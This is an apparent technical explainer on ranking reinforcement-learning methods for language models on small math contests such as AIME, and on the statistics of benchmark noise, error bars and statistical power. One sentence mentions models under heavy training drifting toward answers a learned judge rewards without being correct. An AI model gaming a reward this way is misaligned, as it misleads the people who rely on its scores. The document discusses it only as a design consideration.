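# Ranking reinforcement learning methods for language models on small mathematics contests

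## Contest benchmarks and how training methods are ranked on them

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes attempts like the correct ones more likely. Researchers have proposed many RLVR algorithms, most of them modifications of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). They usually support a new algorithm with a table of scores on mathematics contests, especially the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students with 30 problems a year. The new algorithm typically scores a few percentage points higher than the others in the table.

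Such a lead, on so few problems, may not be evidence about the algorithm. That depends partly on statistics and partly on how the researchers trained and tested the models. The comparisons mostly use small models with openly downloadable weights, around 1 to 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of how good the strongest AI systems are at mathematics.

### How RLVR and GRPO work

A training step starts with a batch of problems. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the work that made RLVR famous, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI used 32 problems per step and sampled 16 answers to each. The model must put its final answer in a fixed place, usually a box, so that a program can extract it and compare it with the known answer. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward as 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The reasoning before the final answer is not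 graded, though DeepSeek-AI added a second reward for keeping to the required format. Mathematics suits this scheme because its answers are unambiguous. The scheme also needs no learned judge, which DeepSeek-AI avoided because models under heavy training tend to drift toward answers that score well with the judge without being right.

The algorithm then has to turn those ones and zeros into changes to the model. GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where it still worked with a learned judge. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of the group of answers to the same problem. Each answer gets an "advantage":

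A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the answer's reward, m is the mean reward of its group and s is the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model gives four answers to a problem and one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If two are right, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

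GRPO assigns an answer's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in it. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. To limit these changes, GRPO divides each token's probability under the updated model by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. Once this ratio leaves a set range, commonly 0.8 to 1.2, "clipping" stops the token from contributing to updates that would move the ratio further out.

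*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes each variant as GRPO "with one or two terms changed", which is a fair description of most of them. *DAPO* (2025) sets separate lower and upper clipping limits so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens can increase more. It also changes the sampling to keep only groups that contain both right and wrong answers. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) explains that DAPO also adds a reward term to discourage overly long answers, which slow training.

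Another well-known variant, Dr. GRPO, removes two divisions from GRPO that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies as sources of bias. Dividing by the length of an answer makes the penalty per token smaller for long wrong answers, so training discourages rambling less. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. In the four-answer example, this second division raises the total weight of the group with one right answer from 75% to 87% of that of the group with two.

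These methods are modest edits to one formula. There is no strong reason to expect large differences between them, which matters for the choice of test.

### The usual test sets

| Test set | Problems | Content |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 2025, 2026 | 30 each | Invitational high-school contest, integer answers from 0 to 999 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 or 83 | American Mathematics Competitions, the easier contests below AIME |
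| HMMT February | 30 in 2025, 33 in 2026 | Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament |
| Minerva Math | 272 | Undergraduate-level science and mathematics |
| MATH-500 | 500 | Subset of a larger collection of competition-style problems |
| OlympiadBench | about 675 as commonly used | Olympiad-level problems |

Two papers that both report AMC scores may have used different sets of problems. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) and *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) each list 40 problems, while Wu and Zhang's group lists 83 under the plain name "AMC".

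The contests became standard for practical reasons. A program can mark an AIME answer by comparing two integers, and with a thousand possible answers, a blind guess is almost never right. The problems are also hard enough to leave room for improvement. Yin and colleagues started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek-AI trained on the output of its large one. Before any further training, it averaged 72.0% on MATH-500 but only 32.4% on AIME 2024 and 9.9% on HMMT. The tests also take little compute to run, since 32 attempts at every problem produce 960 answers for AIME, compared with 16,000 for MATH-500. Each year's contest also has new problems that can't have been in older models' training data.

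Precedent is probably another reason researchers rank training methods on small contests. *DeepSeek-R1* reported as its headline result that RLVR raised a large model's score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. Thirty problems are plenty to establish a 62-point rise. Researchers then used the same benchmark to compare GRPO with its variants, which requires detecting much smaller differences.

### Scores and seeds

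A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers normally want to measure pass@1, the probability that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over the problems. They estimate it with avg@k, which means they sample k answers to each problem and average their correctness. On the small contests, k is most often 8, 16 or 32. On larger sets, many researchers sample one answer per problem and call the result pass@1.

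Pass@k, by contrast, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A problem that a model solves in 8 of 32 attempts counts as a quarter of a problem in avg@32 and a whole problem in pass@32. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) warns against confusing the two and gives the example of a model with an avg@16 of 82.29% and a pass@16 of 93.33%.

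Choosing between avg@32 and pass@32 can reverse a ranking. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, ordinary RLVR training raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's avg@32 on AIME 2024 from 32.4% to 34.9%, but lowered its pass@32 from 76.7% to 56.7%. The trained model gave correct answers slightly more often but solved fewer different problems.

Scores on 30 problems also change in fixed steps. *Residual Advantage* (2026) gives the step sizes for eight samples per problem as 100/240, or 0.42 points, for avg@8 and 100/30, or 3.33 points, for pass@8.

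A score depends on two kinds of random seed. A seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, and reusing it under the same conditions should reproduce the same random choices. The evaluation seed affects the answers a finished model generates on the test. The training seed affects the whole training run, including which answers the model samples and learns from, so changing it produces a different model. Yin and colleagues fixed the evaluation seed at 42, which helps others repeat the result, but the result still comes from one random draw.

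Papers that mention "seeds" without saying which kind can mislead readers. Liu and colleagues specify that their five "data seeds" determine which 2,048 problems are used for training, while the training seed stays at its default.

### A typical results table

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) introduces ConSPO, an algorithm that trains the model by contrasting each right answer with the wrong answers to the same problem. Its main table is typical of papers that compare these methods. Every method in the table starts from the same model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The AIME, HMMT and AMC columns give avg@32, and the MATH-500 and OlympiadBench columns give pass@1, all as percentages. Bold marks the best entry in each column.

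| Method | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AMC | HMMT 2025 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 79.2 | 37.6 | 52.8 | 9.7 | 20.9 | 20.7 | 13.9 | 33.5 |
| GRPO | 85.4 | 46.5 | 64.4 | 11.7 | 28.6 | 22.9 | 20.4 | 40.0 |
| DAPO | 86.0 | 50.2 | 66.2 | 13.5 | 28.6 | 22.9 | 20.8 | 41.2 |
| Dr. GRPO | 83.4 | 46.7 | 63.5 | 10.7 | 27.4 | 22.0 | 19.5 | 39.0 |
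| DisCO | 86.6 | 49.3 | 66.5 | 14.4 | 28.3 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 41.7 |
| GMPO | 87.0 | 49.0 | 70.0 | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.6 | 23.8 | 42.7 |
| CISPO | 87.2 | 47.6 | 65.2 | 13.3 | 31.4 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 41.5 |
| SAPO | 87.2 | 50.4 | 70.1 | 12.8 | 30.6 | 25.3 | 23.3 | 42.8 |
| ConSPO | **88.8** | **51.1** | **70.4** | **14.9** | **34.7** | **26.7** | **23.9** | **44.4** |

The lower rows list more methods from the same family. DisCO recasts the objective as distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, GMPO takes a geometric mean over tokens, and CISPO and SAPO soften the clipping.

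ConSPO leads every column, but its leads are very uneven. On AIME 2026 it beats GMPO by 23.9 to 23.8, which is 229 correct answers against 228, given 30 problems and 32 samples per problem. Its average lead over SAPO, the strongest rival, is about 1.5 points. The average gives each column equal weight, so a test of 30 problems counts for as much as one of 500. About three quarters of the summed lead over SAPO comes from the three AIME contests and HMMT, which have 120 problems in all. AIME 2024 alone accounts for more than a third of the summed lead.

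The table gives a single number per cell, without error bars. The experimenters scored each method every 100 training steps and reported its best performance.

Other tables have coarser scores. *Adapt to Thrive! Adaptive Power-Mean Policy Optimization for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports single-answer AIME scores such as 13.3, 16.7 and 20.0, which are four, five and six problems correct out of 30. With one of its starting models, the paper's method leads DAPO by one problem on AIME 2024 and trails GMPO by one problem on AIME 2025.

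### From a higher score to a better algorithm

A higher score in such a table supports the conclusion that one algorithm is better than another only if three conditions hold. The trained model must really be better at problems of this kind, the algorithm must be the cause rather than some other difference in how the researchers trained or tested the two models, and the advantage must return when somebody else trains a new model with the same algorithm. The last condition matters because people adopt an algorithm to train new models, rather than for the sake of one finished 1.5-billion-parameter model.

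The ConSPO experiments themselves give some reason to doubt such rankings. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the three best-known methods rank in the order DAPO, GRPO, Dr. GRPO, with averages of 41.2, 40.0 and 39.0. On the 7-billion-parameter model from the same series, the order reverses, with Dr. GRPO at 55.3, GRPO at 55.1 and DAPO at 53.6. The better algorithm may depend on the size of the model, or the order may be largely accidental, and the two tables aren't enough to tell which.

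Researchers also interpret gaps of this size in opposite ways. Yin and colleagues compared the same three methods on the smaller model using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the full model. The averages were 40.5 for GRPO, 42.0 for Dr. GRPO and 42.5 for DAPO. They concluded that the choice of algorithm made no statistically significant difference, although this two-point spread is wider than ConSPO's lead over SAPO.

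The inference holds only if four conditions are met. First, the lead must be larger than the chance variation in scores, which arises both because a model answers differently on different tries and because the contest happened to contain these 30 problems.

The methods being compared also need to be trained and tested under the same conditions. Different groups report very different scores for the same untrained model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Its score is 6.7% in Huang and colleagues' paper, 20.9% in the ConSPO table, and 32.4% in Yin and colleagues' paper. This spread is many times larger than the usual gap between algorithms, so a new method's score under one group's conditions can't be compared with a rival's score copied from another group's paper.

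The third requirement is clean test data, meaning that neither the problems nor their answers appeared in the model's training data. Public contests may not meet this requirement. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* identifies 53 problems, in a pool of 135 AIME problems from 2022 to 2026, that overlap with the training set released with DAPO.

Finally, the comparison needs more than one training run per method. Liu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with plain GRPO five times, changing only which problems went into the training set, and its average score over six test sets ranged from 24.65% to 34.67%. Two runs of the same algorithm can therefore differ by ten points just because their training problems differ.

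## How far a score on thirty problems can move by chance

Whether chance could produce a two-point lead depends first on how precisely the test measures a single model. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calls variation in a model's answers to the same problem prediction noise, and variation from the choice of problems data noise. Sampling more answers per problem reduces prediction noise, but reducing data noise requires more problems.

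### Splitting the variance

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) derives the split from the single assumption that the test problems are drawn at random from a very large, imaginary collection of similar problems. For each problem, the model has a success rate x, the probability that a single attempt is correct. The goal is to estimate the average of x over the whole collection.

One attempt at one problem scores 1 or 0. This score equals x plus a random error that averages zero for every problem, so the error is uncorrelated with x and the two variances simply add up. Statisticians call this the law of total variance:

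Var(one answer) = Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)]

The first term measures how much success rates differ between problems, and it produces the data noise. The second is the variance of a right-or-wrong answer to a given problem, averaged over problems, and it produces the prediction noise. A test with n problems divides both terms by n. Sampling k answers to each problem divides only the second term by k:

Var(score) = Var(x) / n + E[x(1 − x)] / (n × k)

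The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the score, is the square root of this.

Two extreme models illustrate the two kinds of noise. One always solves 15 of the 30 problems and never solves the others. It scores exactly 50% on every run, so it has no prediction noise, but another year's contest might contain 12 or 18 problems of the sort it can solve. The other model has a 50% chance of solving each problem, so its score varies from run to run, but the choice of problems adds no variation. With one answer per problem, both models have the same total standard error of 9.1 points. The variance of a right-or-wrong answer is p(1 − p), where p is the average success rate, however that variance divides between the two kinds of noise.

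*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that such decompositions are already standard in educational measurement, where the scores usually belong to people and the unwanted variation comes from the raters.

### Thirty problems of evenly spread difficulty

Real models fall between the two extremes. Miller works through a case in which success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. Then Var(x) is 1/12 and E[x(1 − x)] is 1/6, which add up to 1/4. For 30 problems with one answer each, this gives

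- data noise of √(1/12 ÷ 30), or 5.3 points
- prediction noise of √(1/6 ÷ 30), or 7.5 points
- a total standard error of √(1/4 ÷ 30), or 9.1 points.

The two components add as squares, so the total is less than their sum and depends mostly on the larger component. The table shows how the standard errors, in percentage points, change as the number of answers per problem grows.

| Answers per problem | Prediction noise | Data noise | Total |
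|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 32 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| 64 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 |

The first few extra answers reduce the total noise a lot, but later ones barely change it. Going from 8 answers to 64 takes eight times as much computing and removes half a point. Even an unlimited number of answers would leave 5.3 points. Miller advises sampling until prediction noise is small next to data noise, then stopping. Lowering the model's temperature, so that it answers less randomly, does not solve the problem, because it can turn prediction noise into data noise.

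Sampling more answers per problem does not reduce the data noise, which comes from having few problems. With 300 answers in total, ten attempts at each of 30 problems give a total standard error of 5.8 points, while one attempt at each of 300 problems gives 2.9. A single year of AIME has only 30 problems, so only the first design is possible. Pooling the 2024, 2025 and 2026 contests gives 90 problems and reduces the data noise to 3.0 points.

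Sixty-four answers to each of 30 problems make 1,920 marks. Treating these as independent observations gives a standard error of 1.1 points instead of 5.4. Miller warns against pooling answers this way. The correct method is to average the answers to each problem, then compute the standard error from the 30 averages.

Models' real success rates tend to cluster near 0% and 100%, although an even spread makes the arithmetic easier. Wang finds that a U-shaped curve, the Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, fits the data well on the benchmarks he examined. Under that curve, the two variance terms are equal. For a model that averages 50% on 30 problems with one answer per problem, data noise and prediction noise are each 6.5 points. Sampling more answers does not reduce the data noise. Assuming an even spread therefore probably makes a 30-problem contest look somewhat more precise than it is.

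### Measured prediction noise

The prediction-noise column is easy to check by running one model repeatedly on one test. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain their choice of 64 answers per AIME problem by reporting standard errors on AIME 2024 of 1.8 points with 16 answers, 1.2 with 32 and 0.7 with 64. These are close to the table's 1.9, 1.3 and 0.9. Their last figure is a little low, since doubling the number of answers should divide the error by 1.4. They may have drawn the answers from a limited pool, as they did for another measurement in the same work, where they generated 128 answers per problem and sampled from those. Two draws of 64 from such a pool would overlap heavily.

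*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), which trains a model to criticize its own reasoning as it goes, includes a similar check. It splits 128 answers per problem into 16 separate evaluations of eight answers each. On AIME 2024 the 16 scores averaged 27.7% with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, as Wang's curve predicts for a model at that level. On an 83-problem AMC set the standard deviation was only 0.9 points. Pass@k is noisier than an average, and in the same experiment the standard deviation of pass@8 on AIME was 5.5 points.

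*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) measures how much DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's score on AIME 2025 varies by chance. The researchers generated 512 answers per problem and repeatedly drew smaller samples from them. Scores based on 16 answers per problem varied by several points, scores based on 32 were still noisy, and scores based on 128 clustered tightly. The researchers recommend at least 64 answers per problem and use 128.

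They also give an approximate formula for the variance, p(1 − p) divided by the number of answers. It overstates the prediction noise because it treats all problems as equally hard. In Miller's example, it gives a variance of 1/4 per answer where the correct value is 1/6. It also errs in the other direction by leaving out the variance from the choice of problems. The formula therefore implies that enough sampling can make the error as small as one likes, which holds only for the score on those 30 problems, not for the model's success rate on problems like them.

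The standard errors in *AceReason-Nemotron* also leave out data noise, which is probably seven to nine times as large as the "0.7" beside an AIME score. A reader may mistake that 0.7 for the whole uncertainty.

### Twenty runs of nine models

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) published the best-known measurement of run-to-run variation in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They ran nine open models, each with about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, 20 times each on AIME 2024, the 40-problem version of AMC 2023, and MATH-500. They changed only the evaluation seed between runs, keeping the hardware, software and decoding settings the same, and scored one answer per problem in each run.

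They describe the result as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points across seeds, but the upper figure can't be right. The standard deviation of a right-or-wrong answer is largest, at 0.5, when the chance of success is 50%. The average of 30 independent answers therefore has a standard deviation of at most 0.5/√30, or 9.1 points. The maximum is 7.9 points for 40 problems and 2.2 for 500. The standard deviation could exceed these limits only if answers within a run tended to succeed or fail together, and there is no reason to expect that from a change of seed.

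The figures make sense as ranges, meaning the gap between a model's best and worst run. The chart's caption supports this reading, since it mentions only variation of up to 15% on AIME and 13% on AMC. Among 20 draws from a bell curve, the highest and lowest are on average 3.7 standard deviations apart, so a gap of 15 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4. The lower figure of 5 points is also plausible as a range on MATH-500, where a standard deviation of 5 would be impossible.

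A later table by Hochlehnert and colleagues gives actual standard deviations over ten runs for a longer list of models, and none exceeds 8.9 points on the AIME contests. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averages 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Taking 15 points as the standard deviation would therefore overstate the noise for this model about threefold. Even with a standard deviation of 4.8, about one run in three lands more than 4.8 points from the model's average, which is more than the lead that most new algorithms report.

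These numbers can also be used to estimate data noise for a real model. At an average of 28.7%, the total standard error with one answer per problem is √(0.287 × 0.713 ÷ 30), or 8.3 points. Prediction noise is 4.8 points. Subtracting its square from the square of the total and taking the square root gives data noise of about 6.7 points. This estimate is rough, because ten runs determine a standard deviation only to within about 25%, but a range of 5.5 to 7.5 points seems safe. The estimate is again larger than the 5.3 points in the evenly spread example.

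Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on small tests. For this model, that cuts the prediction noise from 4.8 points to 1.5 but leaves the other 6.7 points of noise unchanged.

Wang shows that researchers can estimate prediction noise far more precisely from the answers to individual problems than from the spread of a few run averages. In his simulation of 100 questions with five answers each, the variance estimate from the five run averages had an error variance about 500 times that of the question-by-question estimate. The question-by-question estimate requires no further sampling, only a record of which answers were correct.

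### Error bars for a small test

The usual error bar is a 95% confidence interval, which is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent observations roughly follows a bell curve. If the method is sound, 95% of the intervals it produces in repeated experiments should contain the true value.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulated tests to measure how often 95% intervals contain the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each one simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes, with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then computed intervals by several methods. The usual intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. For 30 questions, a direct calculation under the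 same assumptions gives about 87%.

The method fails because it uses the observed score twice, once as the center of the interval and once to estimate its width. When a model gets every problem wrong, the estimated standard error is √(0 × 1 ÷ 30) = 0, so the interval has no width, and the same happens when it gets every problem right. If every true success rate is equally likely, as in the simulation, then so is every count of correct answers from 0 to 30, and 2 of those 31 counts give a zero-width interval that misses the true rate. When the score is close to 0% or 100%, the interval is also too narrow and may include impossible values below 0% or above 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found both defects in real results on the 15 problems of the second AIME paper of 2025.

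A better interval, published by the statistician Edwin Wilson in 1927, asks which true success rates would make the observed score unsurprising. For each candidate rate p it computes the standard error from p itself, and it keeps p if the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving for p gives, with s for the observed score and z = 1.96,

center = (s + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

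For 9 correct answers out of 30, the interval is centered at 32.3% with a half-width of 15.6 points, so it runs from about 17% to 48%.

The Bayesian alternative starts from a prior, a distribution of belief about the success rate before the test. Bowyer and colleagues use a flat prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After c correct answers out of n, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + c, 1 + n − c), and its middle 95% is the interval. For 9 out of 30, the distribution is Beta(10, 22). Given the flat prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval. Many readers wrongly interpret a confidence interval this way. In the simulations, the intervals from both methods contained the true rate about as often as intended, even with few questions. Bowyer and colleagues found that the flat-prior intervals are too wide when the true rates cluster in a way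 that the prior ignores.

| Correct out of 30 | Usual interval | Wilson | Bayesian, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 11.4% | 0.1% to 11.2% |
| 3 | −0.7% to 20.7% | 3.5% to 25.6% | 3.6% to 25.8% |
| 9 | 13.6% to 46.4% | 16.7% to 47.9% | 16.7% to 48.0% |

For a score of 9 out of 30, the choice of interval method matters little. All three intervals are more than 30 percentage points wide, which is a bigger problem than the differences between them. The better methods matter when scores are near 0% or 100%, and small models often score around 10% on HMMT and the harder AIME years.

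These intervals are for one answer per problem. A model that gets 576 of 1,920 answers right also scores 30%, but using those counts in Wilson's formula repeats the pooling mistake and gives 28% to 32%. For averages over many answers, the simplest correct method is Miller's standard error, computed from the 30 per-problem averages, though it too relies on the central limit theorem. A Bayesian version needs a two-level model, with one level for how success rates vary between problems and one for the answers to each problem. Bowyer and colleagues suggest this kind of model for pass@k.

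### Whether other problems matter

The discussion of data noise so far assumes that the 30 problems represent a larger collection. Not everyone agrees that this uncertainty belongs in the error bar. AIME 2024 is a fixed list that every laboratory uses, and a model's average score on it can be estimated precisely with enough sampling. For readers who want only that average, data noise is irrelevant and the standard errors in *AceReason-Nemotron* are correct.

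Wang agrees that error bars need to include only prediction noise when the particular questions are themselves the goal. His examples are a driving test whose questions are public and important open problems in science, where one solution is valuable whatever it implies about others. But on most benchmarks, he argues, people care about the ability behind the score, so error bars that leave out data noise are wrong. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) treats the two aims as separate claims and develops guarantees for curves that show how accuracy grows with the number of sampled answers. The basic guarantee covers only the listed questions, and extending it to unseen ones requires an extra margin that shrinks only as the number of questions grows. For a single score on 30 problems at 95% confidence, that margin is about 25 points either way. This worst-case bound assumes nothing about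 how difficulty varies, whereas the evenly spread example gives a margin of about 10 points.

A better objection is that AIME problems are not a random sample. The organizers arrange each exam from easier to harder problems, so two years' exams should resemble each other more than two random draws would. The formula may therefore overstate the data noise.

Scores from different years suggest that the estimate of data noise isn't much too high. Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and got 52.3% on AIME 2024 and 39.0% on AIME 2025. Prediction noise in the difference is only 2.7 points, too small to explain the 13.3-point gap. Data noise could explain it, since the difference between two independent sets of 30 problems has a standard error of 7.5 points in the evenly spread example and about 9 under Wang's curve. Leaked 2024 problems are another possible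 cause. In the ConSPO table, the smaller model's score also drops by about seven points between the 2025 and 2026 contests.

Recommending a training algorithm because of its AIME 2024 results implies that it will also work well on new problems. The uncertainty in that claim therefore includes data noise, the variation in scores due to the choice of test problems. Part of this noise cancels when two models answer the same problems.

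## How large a gain must be before thirty problems can show it

More of the noise cancels when the two models tend to fail the same problems. In Wang's example, one model scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's. The second model may have had easier problems. If both had taken the same exam, easier problems could not explain the ten-point gap, so it would be stronger evidence that the second model is better.

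### Unpaired and paired standard errors

If two models answer separate sets of problems, their chance errors are independent and the variances add:

SE(unpaired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

In the evenly spread example with 32 answers per problem, each model's score has a standard error of 5.4 points, so the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of 7.7 points. Researchers usually call a difference significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 15 points here, because two equally good models would differ by that much in only 5% of comparisons.

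Miller recommends a paired comparison whenever both models answer the same problems. The analyst subtracts one model's score from the other's on each problem, then computes the standard error from the n differences:

SE(paired) = (standard deviation of the differences) / √n

The variance again splits into data noise and prediction noise. With x_A and x_B for the two models' success rates on a problem, and k answers from each model, it is V/n, where

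V = Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B) + E[x_A(1 − x_A)]/k + E[x_B(1 − x_B)]/k

Pairing reduces noise through the covariance term, which is large when both models do well on the same problems. If a new method raised the success rate by exactly three points on every problem, the gain would be three points whichever problems the contest contained, and the data noise would vanish. A method that does better on some problems and worse on others can have the same average gain, but its measured gain depends heavily on which problems the contest contains. Pairing does not reduce the last two terms, because the models' random errors on a given problem are independent.

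Pairing requires no extra computing, but it needs the result on each problem, and most papers report only averages. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes software that runs paired tests from a table of per-problem results. Its demonstration had to compare nine models with an unpaired test because their per-question results were not public.

With one answer per problem, a paired test counts only the problems that one model solves and the other misses. If the models are equally good, each of these problems is equally likely to favor either one. The probability that all of them favor the same model is 6.3% for five problems and 3.1% for six. A new method must therefore gain at least six problems out of 30, or 20 percentage points, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, and more if it loses any.

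In one comparison, Huang and colleagues report 20.0% on AIME 2024 for their method and 13.3% for GMPO, a lead of two problems. Even if the models disagreed only on those two problems, two equally good models would show a lead this large, in one direction or the other, half the time. The table lists ±0.0 beside both scores, but that figure excludes data noise.

### Power and the minimum detectable effect

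A significance test limits how often equally good models appear to differ, but it can still miss a real gain. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) defines power as the probability that a test detects a true effect. Studies usually aim for power of at least 80%. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a test detects with that probability.

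Miller's formula gives the number of problems needed to detect a true difference δ. At 5% significance and 80% power it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

Solving for δ gives the minimum detectable effect:

δ = 2.80 × √(V/n)

An observed gain must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. If the true gain were exactly that size, the observed gain would fall short half the time. For the observed gain to be significant 80% of the time, the true gain must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that threshold.

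Take two models whose success rates both spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. Each answers 30 problems 32 times. Then

- the data part of V is 2 × 1/12 × (1 − 0.9), or 1/60
- the prediction part is 2 × 1/6 ÷ 32, or 1/96
- the standard error of the difference is √((1/60 + 1/96) / 30), or 3.0 points
- the minimum detectable effect is 2.80 × 3.0, or 8.4 points.

An observed lead of 5.9 points would be significant, but a true lead would have to be at least 8.4 points to produce a significant result reliably. With one answer per problem, the prediction part grows to 1/3 and the minimum detectable effect grows to about 30 points.

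Detecting a true gain of 2 points takes about 530 problems with 32 answers each, or nearly 18 years of AIME problems. Because the formula divides by the square of the gain, δ, a 1-point gain takes four times as many problems, about 2,100, and a 5-point gain takes about 85.

These figures shift a little with the assumptions. For models that average 50%, Wang's U-shaped curve gives minimum detectable effects of 9.3 points with 32 answers per problem and 27 points with one answer. The normal distribution's multipliers are also slightly too small for 30 problems, and using Student's t distribution raises the 8.4 points to about 8.7. Miller's example mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9 for two models whose scores are evenly spread and have a correlation of 0.5. Those assumptions give a variance of 1/12, so the 969 questions it derives for a 3-point difference should be about 727.

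### How the answer changes with the correlation

The correlation of 0.9 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The table varies the correlation and keeps everything else in the example fixed. Effects are in percentage points on 30 problems.

| Correlation of success rates | Minimum detectable effect, 1 answer | 32 answers | Unlimited answers | Problems needed for a 2-point gain, 32 answers |
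|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as unpaired) | 36 | 21.5 | 20.9 | 3,470 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 15.7 | 14.8 | 1,840 |
| 0.7 | 32 | 12.6 | 11.4 | 1,190 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 8.4 | 6.6 | 530 |
| 0.95 | 30 | 7.0 | 4.7 | 370 |
| 0.99 | 30 | 5.6 | 2.1 | 240 |

Papers that compare RLVR methods commonly report gains of 1 to 5 points. With 32 answers per problem, a single AIME contest can't reliably detect a 5-point gain at any correlation in the table. With one answer per problem, the correlation hardly matters, because prediction noise is much larger than the other sources of noise.

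Before RLVR, some language research also reported gains too small for its test sets to detect reliably. Card and colleagues compared published improvements on nine data sets with each set's minimum detectable effect, the smallest gain it could reliably detect. On the three smallest sets, the average reported improvement was below that minimum. The smallest had 147 items, a minimum detectable effect of 5.3 points and an average reported gain of 1.7 points.

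It isn't obvious which row of the table applies to real models. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of leading models. Those figures can't be compared directly with the table's first column, because random variation in the answers weakens the correlation between scores. In the evenly spread example with one answer per problem, success rates that correlate at 0.9 produce scores that correlate at only 0.3.

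In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) measured the benefit of pairing on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. A paired test needed fewer questions than an unpaired one in every case, by a median factor of 2.15. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula is paired.) Pairing has limits even on large tests. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighboring models in the top ten were smaller than 2.80 paired standard errors.

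### Wang's measurements on all pairs of models

Wang computed paired noise for every pair of models on many benchmarks, using millions of answers to individual questions. He found that the total noise in a difference is predictable from the accuracy alone. With one answer per question, the standard error of the difference between two similar models is about the same as that of one model's score:

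SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A) = √(p(1 − p)/n)

This follows from Wang's U-shaped curve, under which half the variance is data noise. If two models have the same success rate on every question, pairing removes the data noise from the variance of their difference, leaving a variance equal to that of one score.

The rule is useful for reading published tables because it doesn't require per-problem results. For two models near 20% on AIME with one answer per problem, it gives a standard error of 7.3 points. Huang and colleagues' method leads GMPO by two problems, or 6.7 points, which is less than one standard error.

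Wang also found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons. On MATH-500, with about 1,000 answers per question, the data part of the standard error was typically less than half the prediction part. Most of the data noise cancels when similar models are compared, so averaging over more answers increases statistical power more than it would for a single score. Data noise can be larger at low temperatures, however. On CRUXEval, a code-reasoning benchmark, it exceeded prediction noise at a temperature of 0.2 but was smaller at 0.8, while the total barely changed.

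Wang illustrates the combined effect of pairing and averaging with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for typical models near 50%.

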